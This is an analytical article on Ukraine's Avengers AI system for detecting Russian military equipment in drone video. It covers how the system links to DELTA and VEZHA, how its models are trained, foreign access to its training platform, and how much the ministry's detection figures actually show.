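# Avengers: the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's AI system for detecting Russian military equipment

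## What is Avengers, and how does it turn video into marked targets?

Avengers is computer-vision software that finds Russian military vehicles and weapons in video from drones and fixed cameras. It belongs to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, whose Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies (the Innovation Center) develops it. The software marks objects that look like military equipment, such as tanks or howitzers, and a person then decides what each object is and whether other units should know about it.

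The system became widely known in September 2024 through *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, a Ukrainian Ministry of Defence release named after the deputy minister it quotes. By the ministry's count, the armed forces were automatically detecting 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. The ministry said the software helps operators decide faster and make fewer mistakes from fatigue. Chernohorenko said the next steps were more cloud capacity and integration with drones.

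Soldiers use Avengers through two other pieces of software. The first is DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system, a shared digital map of enemy and friendly forces that authorised users open on a phone, tablet or computer. It came from Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who were experimenting with reconnaissance drones in 2014. *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report by Méheut and Konovalova (2026), recounts that the drones found targets, but reports reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone. The volunteers built DELTA so that everyone could see targets on the same map at once. The ministry had set up the Innovation Center in 2021 to reform how it ran IT projects, and in 2023 the centre took DELTA over from the volunteers, according to *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a study by the Center for Strategic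 and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. DELTA began using machine learning in 2024, at first to pick out enemy forces in video and text.

VEZHA, Ukrainian for "tower", is the DELTA module that streams drone video and lets several people watch it, discuss it and log what they see. Early in the full-scale war, some units had made do with shared online video feeds. In another release, *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence credits the first version of VEZHA to the 411th Separate Battalion "Yastruby", a Territorial Defence unit that built a platform for its own needs. The Innovation Center then turned it into a common platform with help from two other streaming teams, Tube and Raven. The ministry said one gain was independence from outside video services.

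The ministry uses the name VEZHA for the system that carries the video and Avengers for the one that detects targets, but press accounts sometimes confuse the two. United24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, for instance, says that VEZHA itself spots targets.

### From road cameras to drone video

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* includes a case study that gives the fullest account of Avengers' origins. When Russia invaded in February 2022, its columns moved largely by road, and Ukrainian forces urgently needed to know what was moving and where. A team of volunteers collected footage from stationary cameras along major roads and highways, labelled the vehicles in it, and trained models to recognise them. Metadata supplied the location. Fixed road cameras are a relatively easy setting for computer vision because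 the background hardly changes, vehicles pass at roughly the same distance and angle, and the location is already known.

Russian forces withdrew from the north around the beginning of April 2022, and the fighting settled along a front where armoured vehicles no longer drove freely past traffic cameras. The footage and the models the team had trained on it lost much of their value.

Drone video replaced it and was harder to analyse. One drone may film from directly overhead at a great height, so that a tank covers only a few dozen pixels, while another hovers low and films a similar tank from the side. Cameras also differ in resolution. A model trained only on vehicles at roadside distance has little basis for recognising the tank in either picture. There was also far more footage than before. By then the volunteers had become a team within the ministry's DELTA project. According to CSIS,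 the team responded by shifting its focus from building a single recognition program to building the infrastructure for producing many, with standard labelled datasets, a secure place to test outside developers' tools, and connections to the rest of DELTA.

Maksym Korzhenevskyi, who led the group that created Avengers, described seeking funding and approval for it in *We did something we never dreamed of in 2022*, an interview with the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. In April 2022, about when the road footage was becoming less useful, he took the idea to Oleksiy Vyskub, the first deputy minister for digital transformation. He pitched it as a kind of laboratory that might also produce civilian, medical and educational projects. The digital ministry agreed first and helped take the idea to the military. Korzhenevskyi said the digital ministry was easier to persuade than the Defence Ministry,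 which was easier to persuade than the General Staff.

Part of the difficulty was that nobody could promise a result. Korzhenevskyi called the work research and development, a set of hypotheses to test, and said it was impossible to commit in advance to a given performance for a given sum. Korzhenevskyi compared it with Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with AI, having read that Maven was a $100 million effort and assumed it was far out of reach. After later meeting people from Maven, Korzhenevskyi thought the Ukrainian team was really good, and told dev.ua that some models made with Avengers were perhaps the best in the world. The interview includes no test to support the founder's opinion. The patent carries Korzhenevskyi's name, but the Defence Ministry owns the rights.

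### What the software does with a frame

Object detection means working out what is in a picture and where. A detector takes one frame of video, which a computer stores as a grid of numbers representing colour and brightness, and returns a list of rectangles. Each rectangle has a label, such as "tank", and a score for how strongly the pixels inside it match that label. The developers choose a cut-off, and only rectangles that score above it appear on the screen.

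The program learns to do this from annotated frames, which are still images from video in which people have marked and named the objects. Developers also use such frames to test models. In training, the program draws its own rectangles on a frame, compares them with the ones people drew, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the difference. It repeats this over a very large number of frames. Avengers Labs, the ministry's platform for training models, holds more than 5 million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence, infantry and several kinds of drone.

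A detection is one instance of the software marking an object in video as a probable target, before anyone has confirmed it or fired at it. Recall and precision measure how good a detector is. Recall is the share of the real targets visible in the video that the software finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are real targets. If a video shows 20 Russian vehicles and the software marks 12 of them, plus 4 haystacks and wrecks, recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and precision is 12 out of 16, or 75%.

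If the developers lower the cut-off, the system marks more faint shapes under trees, which raises recall but also produces more false alarms, such as haystacks. A system like Avengers can tolerate a fair number of these because a person looks at each detection before it goes any further, but if there are too many, operators will stop checking.

### One stream, from drone to map

Reconnaissance crews near the front broadcast their drones' video into VEZHA. The Ukrainian Defence Ministry's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* reported in 2025 that fixed-wing drones alone accounted for more than 50,000 streams a month. In the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the allied assistance group for Ukraine, describes an operator's dashboard with thirty live feeds. The operator chooses these from a larger pool by unit and area.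 They come from crews supporting the current operation and from neighbouring crews whose cameras cover some of the same area.

Thirty video streams are still too many for one person to watch, and the first task CSIS describes for the AI is ranking them by the number and intensity of events they show, such as fighting or large movements of troops and equipment. CSIS does not explain how the software measures intensity, but it presumably has to detect objects of some kind first.

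According to Andreasen, Avengers continuously scans the video connected to VEZHA, including feeds that an operator does not have open, and looks mainly for vehicles and military equipment. When it marks a probable vehicle, an alert flashes beside the feed. Méheut and Konovalova watched a similar display in an underground command post on the eastern front. It put coloured frames over live drone video: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, and orange where the two were hard to tell apart. A red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line. They do not name the software, so their account is weak evidence that Avengers marks individual people.

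A human operator then looks at the detection and classifies the object as specifically as the picture allows, whether as "howitzer" or only as "car" or "unknown". Several people can watch the same stream in VEZHA and log events together, including destroyed vehicles and artillery strikes as well as live targets. The operator then publishes the entry to a DELTA layer, a set of map objects that users with the right permissions can switch on.

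The entry appears on the map as a symbol linked to a record. Andreasen says the record can hold an image or video, the classification, the coordinates and time, the source, and the name or handle of whoever reported it, so that a drone crew in another unit can write to that person to ask whether the vehicle is still there. Later sightings of the same object are added to its record. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the record of a Russian howitzer, which included the date of the first sighting, the number of attacks on it and the units that had made them. The next unit can see from this whether a gun is already out of action or a certain way of attacking it has failed.

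How a rectangle in a video frame becomes a point on the ground is less well documented. This generally requires the drone's position, the direction and tilt of its camera, and the height of the terrain. In the command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, a duty officer entered the running soldier's coordinates into a computer, and the marker then appeared on the map automatically.

That detail bears on how much of the chain AI has taken over. CSIS, whose paper covers events to the end of 2024, found that human operators still carried out most of the analysis, including the classifying and logging, while the AI's part was growing. Since then the growth seems to have come almost entirely at the detection end. In August 2026 the ministry put the number of drone streams that the system analyses at over 100,000 a month, in a statement that InternetUA reprinted as *Міноборони відкрило доступ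 до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою* (2026), and said that the system finds targets in real time by day and by night. (This is not simply double the 2025 figure, which counted the streams that fixed-wing drones produced.)

Logging seems to work much as it did. In *The Heart of War*, a 2026 report for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka says that operators analyse the footage in VEZHA and place markers on the DELTA map themselves. Andreasen also describes a human reviewing, classifying and publishing detections. That article argues that the US Army should license DELTA, and its opening scene reads like a composite of things Andreasen saw. But an advocate of the system has little reason to understate its automation, which makes the human review more believable. These accounts establish that a person checks the detections but not how carefully, so a unit somewhere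 could still be passing them to the map with barely a glance.

### Live video, recorded video and the cost of computing

Analysing video as it arrives takes a lot of computing power. CSIS puts the load at 30 or more frames a second, each with millions of pixels. At 30 frames a second, a single high-definition stream contains about 60 million pixels every second, and the program has to process them all before the next second of video arrives. If each of the ministry's 100,000 monthly streams lasted an hour, together they would contain nearly 11 billion frames. The ministry does not publish the length of a stream, so that number only gives a sense of scale.

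Developers can greatly reduce computation by skipping frames. A truck at 30 kilometres an hour covers about eight metres in a second, so a detector that processes two or three frames per second would rarely miss it. It is not publicly known whether Avengers does this.

CSIS did learn how the team rationed its computing at the time. The team used live analysis largely to rank streams, as described above. It analysed recorded video after the flight only for the hardest footage, meaning low resolution or high altitude. A small quadcopter such as the Chinese-made Mavic flies low, and a person can usually see a vehicle in its video without help, so a detector adds little for the money. From high up the same vehicle is a smudge, and a tired analyst will miss some vehicles after hours of such footage. The team also found that several small models, each fitted to one type of footage, did better on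 this harder footage than one general model.

By the time anyone analyses recorded video, a moving vehicle will be somewhere else. The video is still useful for finding things that stay in place for a while, such as a dug-in gun or a vehicle under netting. A person watching live is also most likely to overlook these.

This division of labour affects Avengers' measured performance, because a detector that mostly receives bad footage will score worse than an identical one that also receives easy footage. The August 2026 statement suggests that Avengers now runs live on much more video than CSIS described, which fits Andreasen's picture of constant background scanning. If so, the mix of easy and hard footage has probably changed too, and performance figures from different years are not directly comparable.

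### What the ministry has not published

Much more is publicly known about the Avengers workflow than about its models. The detector's architecture, or the type and layout of its neural network, is not public. CSIS describes two types of network that developers commonly use for video, but does not link either to Avengers. Convolutional networks pick out patterns across an image and, in their 3D form, across successive frames. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. The number of models in service, the cut-off scores, the hardware, and the rule for assigning streams to models are also not public. In its earlier study, CSIS found so little public information on the Innovation Center's AI work beyond DELTA that it inferred the centre's priorities from its job advertisements, including those for computer-vision researchers and machine-learning engineers.

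Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since a Russian unit that knew which shapes and angles the detector handles badly could park its vehicles to avoid detection. But it leaves outsiders with almost nothing to test. The ministry reported in 2026, in *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling*, that outside experts had examined DELTA, VEZHA and Avengers against more than 160 requirements and found no deviations. Those requirements covered information security, not how many vehicles the software finds.

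## How are its models trained, and who else can use the data?

According to CSIS, no off-the-shelf product in 2022 could find and classify Russian equipment in drone video, so the Avengers team had to train its own models. The team wanted the models partly to help analysts label footage, but it first needed a dataset of labelled frames to train them on.

### Building the dataset

At one minute a frame, one person working full-time would need about 40 years to hand-label the 5 million frames that the ministry now holds. The ministry did not have enough staff to do this, so volunteers and teams from private companies helped.

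The Avengers team wrote common labelling rules because, with so many people labelling frames, the labels could easily have become inconsistent. One person might mark a burnt-out tank as a tank while another left it out, and a model trained on both would have contradictory examples. According to CSIS, the rules cover the resolution of the footage, the season and the metadata (information stored with a video, such as the time and place of recording), among other things. CSIS does not reproduce the rules, so how they treat wrecks is unknown.

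Consistent labels also let developers extract smaller data sets from the collection, which the team calls a "universal military data set". For example, someone building a detector for winter footage from a high-flying reconnaissance drone could select only the snowy, high-altitude frames.

Five million frames is only about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026) reported that the frames came from tens of thousands of flights. If there were 50,000 flights, each supplied an average of 100 frames, or about three seconds of video. Taking so little from each flight makes sense because neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a model learns little from the second one. Yurii Myronenko, who used to lead the Innovation Center, told Macaulay for *Inside Ukraine’s plans to become a global military data hub* (2026)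 that the ministry handpicks samples to cover different weather and times of day, and that the footage comes from both infrared and daytime cameras.

### Testing on pictures the model has not seen

The Avengers team built a separate validation dataset of labelled frames to test how good its models are. The dataset's content does not overlap with the universal dataset. A model can do well on the frames it trained on by memorising them, but this does not help it with a new video.

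Keeping training and validation data separate takes more care than assigning frames at random. A drone that hovers over a tank for ten seconds records about 300 nearly identical frames. If 250 of them go into training and 50 into validation, the model will recognise the 50 easily and its score will be far too high. It is safer to assign each whole flight to either training or validation. CSIS says the content is separate, but does not say whether the team splits it by flight.

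The validation frames are also deliberately difficult. In an example from CSIS, the validation set for a model trained to detect a particular Russian tank shows that tank in other colours, under camouflage, hidden in bushes and covered by an anti-drone net. A model that has learned to detect a green hull in an open field will miss many of these, and the developers can see which kinds of concealment cause it to fail.

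According to CSIS, the validation set also gives an accurate picture of false alarms. The tank examples alone cannot do that, because they test recall, or whether the model finds a hidden tank. To measure precision, the set also needs frames of haystacks, civilian lorries and empty tree lines, where any detection is a mistake. The team presumably includes such frames, but CSIS does not mention them.

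### Why several small models?

CSIS says the team prefers several small models because of its operational experience. It reports that they were much more accurate than one general model, but gives no accuracy scores.

The result is plausible given how much drone footage varies. A detector can use a tank's turret and wheels in low-altitude footage, but from high up it has to rely on the tank's rough shape, its shadow and perhaps its tracks in the mud. A general model has to learn both kinds of evidence and handle every camera and season, while a model trained only on one drone's high-altitude video can devote all its capacity to the fainter evidence. The team and outside developers have built such specialised models for footage from particular drones and for satellite images.

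Specialised models also have drawbacks. Each one is trained on fewer frames, someone has to maintain them all, and the system has to send each video to the right one. A model for high-altitude video may do badly if the drone descends.

Another reason for drone manufacturers to keep models small is that a detector on a cheap drone has to run on a cheap chip. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies generally train small models on small datasets for this reason and because they can retrain them quickly.

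### Why the models need retraining

A detector can get worse simply because the pictures it receives change. This happened to the first Avengers models when the fighting moved away from the road cameras. Myronenko told Macaulay that developers need a constantly updated dataset because the cameras, distances and angles keep changing. If a drone films from twice as far away with the same lens, a vehicle covers only a quarter as many pixels.

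Russian crews also adapt their vehicles. If they weld on cages or use a new kind of net, the outline changes and the model needs labelled examples of the new one. CSIS concluded that this is why target-recognition models need continuous updates from the battlefield. The validation set has to change as well, or a model could keep its high score while missing the vehicles now at the front.

The ministry has not said publicly how long an update takes. The nearest comparison in CSIS's study is Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by sound. Its team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of weapon. Preparing pictures may well take longer, since people have to label each frame.

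### Training a model without seeing the data

Avengers Labs lets outsiders train models on this dataset without receiving a copy. The frames show ground targets and aircraft such as the Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities.

Myronenko told United24 Media that developers using Avengers Labs submit their training and validation code to the ministry's platform. The code runs there, next to the data, and developers cannot copy or extract the frames, whereas they would normally download them and train a model on their own company's computers. In the interview with Macaulay, Myronenko described a further, very complicated layer of software between the dataset and the client. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model by training it further on selected frames, or evaluate one they have already built.

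By the time of CSIS's study, a drone manufacturer could request footage that matched its product's flight altitude, camera type or resolution, because the metadata had been labelled.

Most of the security claims come from Myronenko, who said that the platform follows frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that Big Four accounting firms audit it every year, and that the state special communications body gave it very high marks. That body seems to be the agency Myronenko used to chair. He did not name the consulting firms that had helped to set up the platform. According to Livingstone, the ministry also says that it anonymises the data and delays its release to protect people who are still fighting. The length of the delay is not public, but it means that outside developers get data on the newest vehicles and nets later.

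These measures protect the frames, but the trained model is meant to be used outside the platform, and some drones carrying it will crash behind Russian lines. An engineer who could run a captured model could test which disguises fool it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their drones' software to make such analysis harder.

### How the platform opened to others

Vetted outside developers were already training models on parts of the dataset when CSIS did its research. Foreign companies were interested too, including the German drone maker Quantum Systems, which planned to train its recognition software on Ukrainian datasets. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026) explained that models need such data to learn how people and machines look and behave on a battlefield.

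On 12 March 2026 Ukraine's cabinet gave this access a legal framework by adopting Resolution No. 310, which set up an experimental project for developing military AI. The law firm Asters summarised the rules in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026). A company sends the ministry a proposal letter and documents showing that it qualifies, and the ministry reviews the proposal within 30 days. Eligible companies include defence contractors and enterprises that the state recognises as critical to the armed forces. An accepted company signs an agreement with the ministry that covers where and for how long it may use the platform, confidentiality, monitoring, liability and subcontractors. Ukrainian companies pay nothing for the licence.

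The resolution also lets foreign defence authorities join under a treaty or an access agreement. It excludes authorities from Russia, states with serious deficiencies in their money-laundering controls, states under certain EU restrictions on arms transfers, and states on Ukraine's list of offshore zones. Nobody may copy or extract the data. Exporting the resulting military products requires a permit from the state export control service.

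In announcing the project, Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko mentioned only a specialised AI platform that the Defence Ministry had developed, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). It was almost certainly Avengers Labs. The Innovation Center developed both, both allow training without direct access to the data, and the ministry's later release on Avengers Labs gives Resolution No. 310 as its terms of participation. Macaulay does describe the March platform and "Avengers AI" as separate systems, but that name refers to the video-analysis software. (Macaulay adds that the software also checks footage to confirm damage to targets.)

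The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine publicly opened Avengers Labs to Ukrainian defence companies in August, announcing in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the first companies had already signed licences. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, dates that release to 10 August. Applicants must have no Russian ties among their owners or managers, no businesses in Russia and no sanctions against them, and they must not be based or operate in occupied territory. Myronenko had said in March that access to the data had been key to the success of Ukrainian companies, so the August announcement seems to have widened an existing arrangement.

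President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and British Prime Minister Andy Burnham then signed an AI partnership in Kyiv on 24 August. The British Prime Minister's Office, in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026), said it would make the UK the first international partner with access to Avengers Labs. Livingstone reported that the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies on 25 September to propose uses for the platform. The ministry was especially interested in technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, describes the firms as able to train on the data, but Britain was still asking for proposals, so the announcement is not evidence that any of them had trained a model. According to Livingstone, Ukraine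 had already shared training data with allies but had not previously given a foreign country access to the training infrastructure.

Denmark followed in November with two documents, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). The two defence ministers signed a letter of intent on AI and data that sets out plans for joint development and a working group. A separate agreement between the Ukrainian ministry and the Danish Defence AI Centre provides the access. Danish companies and research institutes may join the work later.

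### The Brave1 Dataroom

Ukrainian companies can also train and test models in the Brave1 Dataroom. It belongs to Brave1, the state defence-technology cluster that supports manufacturers, while Avengers Labs belongs to the Defence Ministry. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy*, Danylo Tsvyok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, called the Dataroom and Avengers the two main channels for getting datasets to companies.

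In November 2026 Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* reported plans to combine the Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs platforms to develop AI models, particularly ones that detect and intercept Shahed-type drones.

### What does Ukraine get in return?

When Macaulay asked about a fee, Myronenko did not answer directly. He suggested that a partner country might contribute other data, resources or ammunition. He also said that companies from Ukraine's closest partners had priority if they could help with specific military problems. Under Resolution No. 310, each access agreement states whether use is paid or free, so foreign partners could be paying different prices.

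Britain mostly contributes expertise to the exchange. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would support Ukraine with its universities, researchers and technology companies. Three British startups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, are involved in the first pilot projects. One project turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that will protect a British defence site from protesters and people gathering intelligence. The British government says this project uses Ukrainian data, but presumably not labelled pictures of tanks, which would be of little use because the cables sense vibration. Another project explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots, which would be more obviously useful to Ukraine. A defence source told Rozouvan that Britain was considering the Avengers Labs data for decision support and target identification.

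DroneXL (2026) counts a missile deal as part of what Ukraine gets in return under its AI partnership with Britain. Britain had agreed to let the manufacturer, MBDA, release classified information about British components of the SCALP cruise missile, which would help Ukraine assemble it. The British release mentions this decision alongside the partnership, but lists only research and technology support as what Ukraine gets in return. The two may have been negotiated together, but the release does not show that one was given in exchange for the other.

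The Danish forces are to work with Ukraine on new models that both countries' militaries can use, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026). The Danish defence ministry did not say what the models would do or when they would be ready.

Asters' summary mentions no general requirement for partners to give Ukraine the models they train. Ukraine would apparently have to negotiate for them case by case. Without such a clause, it could help a foreign company build a product and then have to buy it.

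### From marking targets to guiding drones

The detector in DELTA, which the ministry credits with finding 70% of enemy targets, was trained on the same dataset. In DELTA, a person looks at each detection on a screen. In its August release, the ministry also named two common uses in which a model trained on the data helps control a drone.

In one, an operator chooses a target and the drone steers itself during the last part of the flight. The model has to keep recognising that target. Self-steering helps when the radio link is poor, which Myronenko said is always a problem on the battlefield.

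In the other, the operator assigns the drone an area, where it detects a target by itself and acts according to what the ministry calls the "mission logic". The ministry does not explain what that logic allows or whether a person has to approve an attack, which matters a great deal for legal responsibility. CSIS found in its earlier study that drones typically did not find, select and attack a target entirely on their own. If the second use includes attacks without further approval, the technology has advanced a great deal in less than two years.

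It also makes false alarms more serious. A drone that searches alone may have no operator to dismiss a haystack, so its developers would need a stricter cut-off than DELTA's, even though the drone would then miss more real targets.

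## What do the published detection figures show?

Nearly all published figures on how much equipment Avengers detects, and how reliably, come from Ukraine's Defence Ministry. The figures are hard to compare because the ministry has counted different things at different times.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | Kateryna Chernohorenko, deputy minister | 12,000 a week | Enemy vehicles and equipment that the software detects automatically |
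| 14 October 2024 | Kateryna Chernohorenko | Over 4,000 a day | "Intelligence targets" that the military identifies with VEZHA |
| May 2025 | The ministry, at the London Defence Conference | 70%; 2.2 seconds | Enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams; time to detect one item |
| 2025 | Yurii Myronenko, deputy minister | Over 50,000 a month | Video streams from fixed-wing drones |
| 8 October 2025 | Denys Shmyhal, defence minister | About 70%; 2.2 seconds on average | Unique pieces of equipment; detection time |
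| Summer 2026 | The ministry | Over 75,000 a day | All video streams in DELTA |
| 10 August 2026 | The ministry | Over 100,000 a month; 70% | Drone streams that the software processes; "all enemy targets" |

The figure of 4,000 targets a day covers more than the AI's own detections. Ukrainska Pravda's *Vezha platform for simultaneous analysis of UAV video integrated into DELTA system* (2024) dates it to three weeks after the 12,000 announcement. It comes to 28,000 a week, more than twice as many, but both figures can be right. Chernohorenko said the military identifies these targets with the help of VEZHA (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*), so the total presumably includes targets people spot by eye. It may also include dugouts and infantry, which are not equipment.

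### Why 12,000 detections are not 12,000 vehicles

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gave its count in "units of enemy vehicles/equipment" in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, but the figure probably counts detections rather than separate vehicles. If four drones each film the same tank once a day for three days and the software marks it every time, that tank adds 12 to the total. At 12,000 a week, the software would mark 624,000 items a year, far more vehicles and guns than Russia could plausibly have near the front, so a large share must be repeats or mistakes.

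Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has acknowledged the repeats, reporting in October 2025 in *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework* that updates had significantly reduced "repeated triggers on static objects". Shmyhal also said, in the ministry's *DELTA reaches over 200,000 registered users, Minister Shmyhal reports*, that duplicates among automatically detected targets had fallen by 30% in three months, but he did not say how many remained.

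Duplicates are difficult to remove even within one video. A detector processes each frame separately, so at five frames a second, a tank that stays in view for ten seconds produces 50 rectangles. A second program, called a tracker, has to link those rectangles to the same tank. Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025) describe such a tracker in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*. Some of them work at the Innovation Center, although the paper does not mention Avengers. Their program creates a numerical description of each detected vehicle and its surroundings, then matches these descriptions from frame to frame. It includes the surroundings because two tanks of the same type look almost identical from the air.

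Kostiv and colleagues tested the tracker on 119 clips from Telegram, X and YouTube, each between 7 and 90 seconds long. The main version made 471 identity switches, or about four per clip, in which it confused one vehicle with another or treated a vehicle it had already seen as a new one. It also had difficulty recognising a vehicle that left the picture for more than a couple of seconds, or one that two drones filmed from different angles. Both situations are common at the front. The ministry might use coordinates to merge some repeat detections afterwards, but it has not said whether it did so before arriving at 12,000.

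The Ukrainian General Staff's published count of Russian equipment losses is a poor check on the detection figures. A lorry that drives past three drones unharmed is counted as three detections, though it is not a loss. The loss count also includes equipment destroyed without being detected by Avengers, such as a gun that artillery hits without the system's help.

DELTA's records are more useful for judging scale. In August 2024, Chernohorenko said that DELTA recorded 600,000 enemy objects a month (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukrainian military destroys 4 mln enemy objects worth $15 bln*, 2024). That is roughly 138,000 a week. Even if each of Avengers' 12,000 weekly detections had become a separate object on the map, the system would have supplied only about 9% of the total, and the rest would have come from people and other sensors.

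A later press figure is much lower. In 2026, United24 Media reported that the system was helping Ukrainian forces detect "thousands of potential targets each month" across roughly 50,000 streams. The earlier figure of 12,000 a week equals about 52,000 a month, or around 36,000 if 30% are removed as duplicates. The lower figure could refer to targets that people had confirmed, but loose wording is more likely, since the same article confuses VEZHA with Avengers. The ministry does not seem to have published a new weekly count since 2024.

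### What is the 70% a share of?

In May 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* that Avengers can identify 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams. Read literally, this figure is recall, meaning that the software finds seven of every ten vehicles visible in the video.

To measure recall, people must mark every vehicle in a sample of video, and the ministry has not said which sample it used. If it was the deliberately difficult validation set, recall on ordinary footage could be higher than 70%. The people marking the sample may also have missed some vehicles. If neither they nor the software noticed a tank under a net, it would not count as a miss, and the measured recall would be too high.

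The wording has changed since. In October 2025 the ministry gave an "accuracy rate" of about 70% in identifying unique pieces of equipment. dev.ua's *Over 130,000 enemy targets hit* (2025) reported this as an increase to 70%, although the ministry had already given that number in May. *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, an article the ministry prepared for the government website Digital State UA, credits Avengers with recognising and classifying 70% of equipment. Classifying is harder because the software has to name the object correctly as well as find it.

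Whether the share refers to unique vehicles or individual frames makes a large difference. Suppose the software has a 20% chance of spotting a particular vehicle in any one frame, and gets five independent chances. It would miss the vehicle every time with probability 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so it would find the vehicle about 67% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because neighbouring frames are not independent, since a tree that hides a tank in one frame usually hides it in the next. But a detector could still find 70% of unique vehicles while missing most of them in any given frame.

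By August 2026 the claim had become 70% of "all enemy targets". The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine did not define the phrase, but its list of targets in the training data includes infantry, Shaheds and reconnaissance drones. It also said that the system now helped identify targets at night, a capability still under development the previous October. If the ministry measured 70% both times, the software improved considerably, because it kept the same score on a harder task, with people appearing much smaller than tanks in drone video. The ministry may instead have reused the earlier figure with broader wording. The announcement includes no test results to show which explanation is correct.

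Andreasen's Modern War Institute article more carefully limits the 70% to equipment visible in *processed* video. "All enemy targets" cannot mean all the targets on the battlefield, or even all those that Ukrainian drones film. Processed video may be a small part of the total. In summer 2026, the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* put the number of streams in DELTA at over 75,000 a day, or about 2.25 million a month. If the ministry counts streams in the same way in both announcements, the 100,000 that the AI processes each month are about 4% of them. Many of the others may come from strike drones whose pilots are already looking at a target, in which case Avengers would have little to add. But any other targets in unprocessed video will be found only if people notice them.

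Neither the 50,000 monthly streams that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in 2025 nor the later 100,000 shows how many targets the software found.

### How many detections are false?

The ministry has published no precision figure. The closest it has come is the October 2025 statement that updates had "significantly reduced false detections", with no number for before or after. In the same statement it used the word "accuracy", which people use for both recall and precision, so it is somewhat unclear which of them the 70% measures. The May 2025 and August 2026 wordings fit recall much better.

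Precision would make a great difference to how anyone should read the weekly count. As an illustration, among 12,000 detections:

- 99% precision would mean 120 false ones
- 95% precision would mean 600
- 80% precision would mean 2,400

None of these figures is an estimate of Avengers' precision. A count of detections also doesn't show how many real targets the software missed, which depends on its recall. In the same illustration, 95% precision would mean that 11,400 of the detections were real. If those were 70% of the real targets visible in the video, the software would have missed about 4,900 others.

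The tracking experiment allows a rough estimate of the precision that might accompany 70% recall. Kostiv and colleagues report that their tracker scored about 51% on a standard measure, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA). MOTA starts at 100% and subtracts missed vehicles, false alarms and identity switches, each as a percentage of the vehicles that people marked across all the frames. Identity switches made up less than one percentage point of the loss, which leaves about 48 points for misses and false alarms together.

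They do not report recall separately. If it was 70%, misses would account for 30 of the 48 points and false alarms for the other 18. Precision would then be about 80%, with 18 false detections for every 70 correct ones. If recall was only 60%, precision would be about 88%. These calculations apply to single frames in public clips, not to separate vehicles in DELTA's streams, and the detector in the experiment may not be the one in service. Still, they show that 80% precision is not an unreasonably pessimistic illustration.

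Precision on a test set can also be misleadingly high if most of the test frames contain a vehicle. Reconnaissance drones spend much of their time over empty fields, where every detection is a false alarm. At five frames a second, a detector processes 18,000 frames an hour, so even one false alarm in every 10,000 frames would mean nearly two an hour for each stream, or almost one a minute for an operator with thirty streams. A tracker can help by dismissing objects that the detector marks only once, which is one of the reasons Kostiv and colleagues give for using a tracker.

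### What takes 2.2 seconds?

In October 2025 the ministry said the average detection time was 2.2 seconds. Digital State UA gives "as little as 2.2 seconds", which would make that the fastest time.

It is also unclear whether the 2.2 seconds start when a vehicle enters the picture, when the drone records the frame, or when the frame reaches the server. Measuring from when the frame reaches the server would leave out the delay in sending video from the front. Processing one frame probably takes less than 2.2 seconds, since many modern detectors can keep up with live video. More likely, the software waits for several frames before it raises an alert. At five frames a second, which Kostiv and colleagues give as a typical rate for processing many streams in the cloud, 2.2 seconds is 11 frames.

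However detection time is defined, the average can only include vehicles that the software found, since the ones it missed have no detection time. It also seems to leave out the time a person takes to check the detection and publish it to the map. That could easily be longer than 2.2 seconds, so cutting the software's time by a second would make little difference to how soon another unit sees the target.

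### Has anyone outside the ministry checked?

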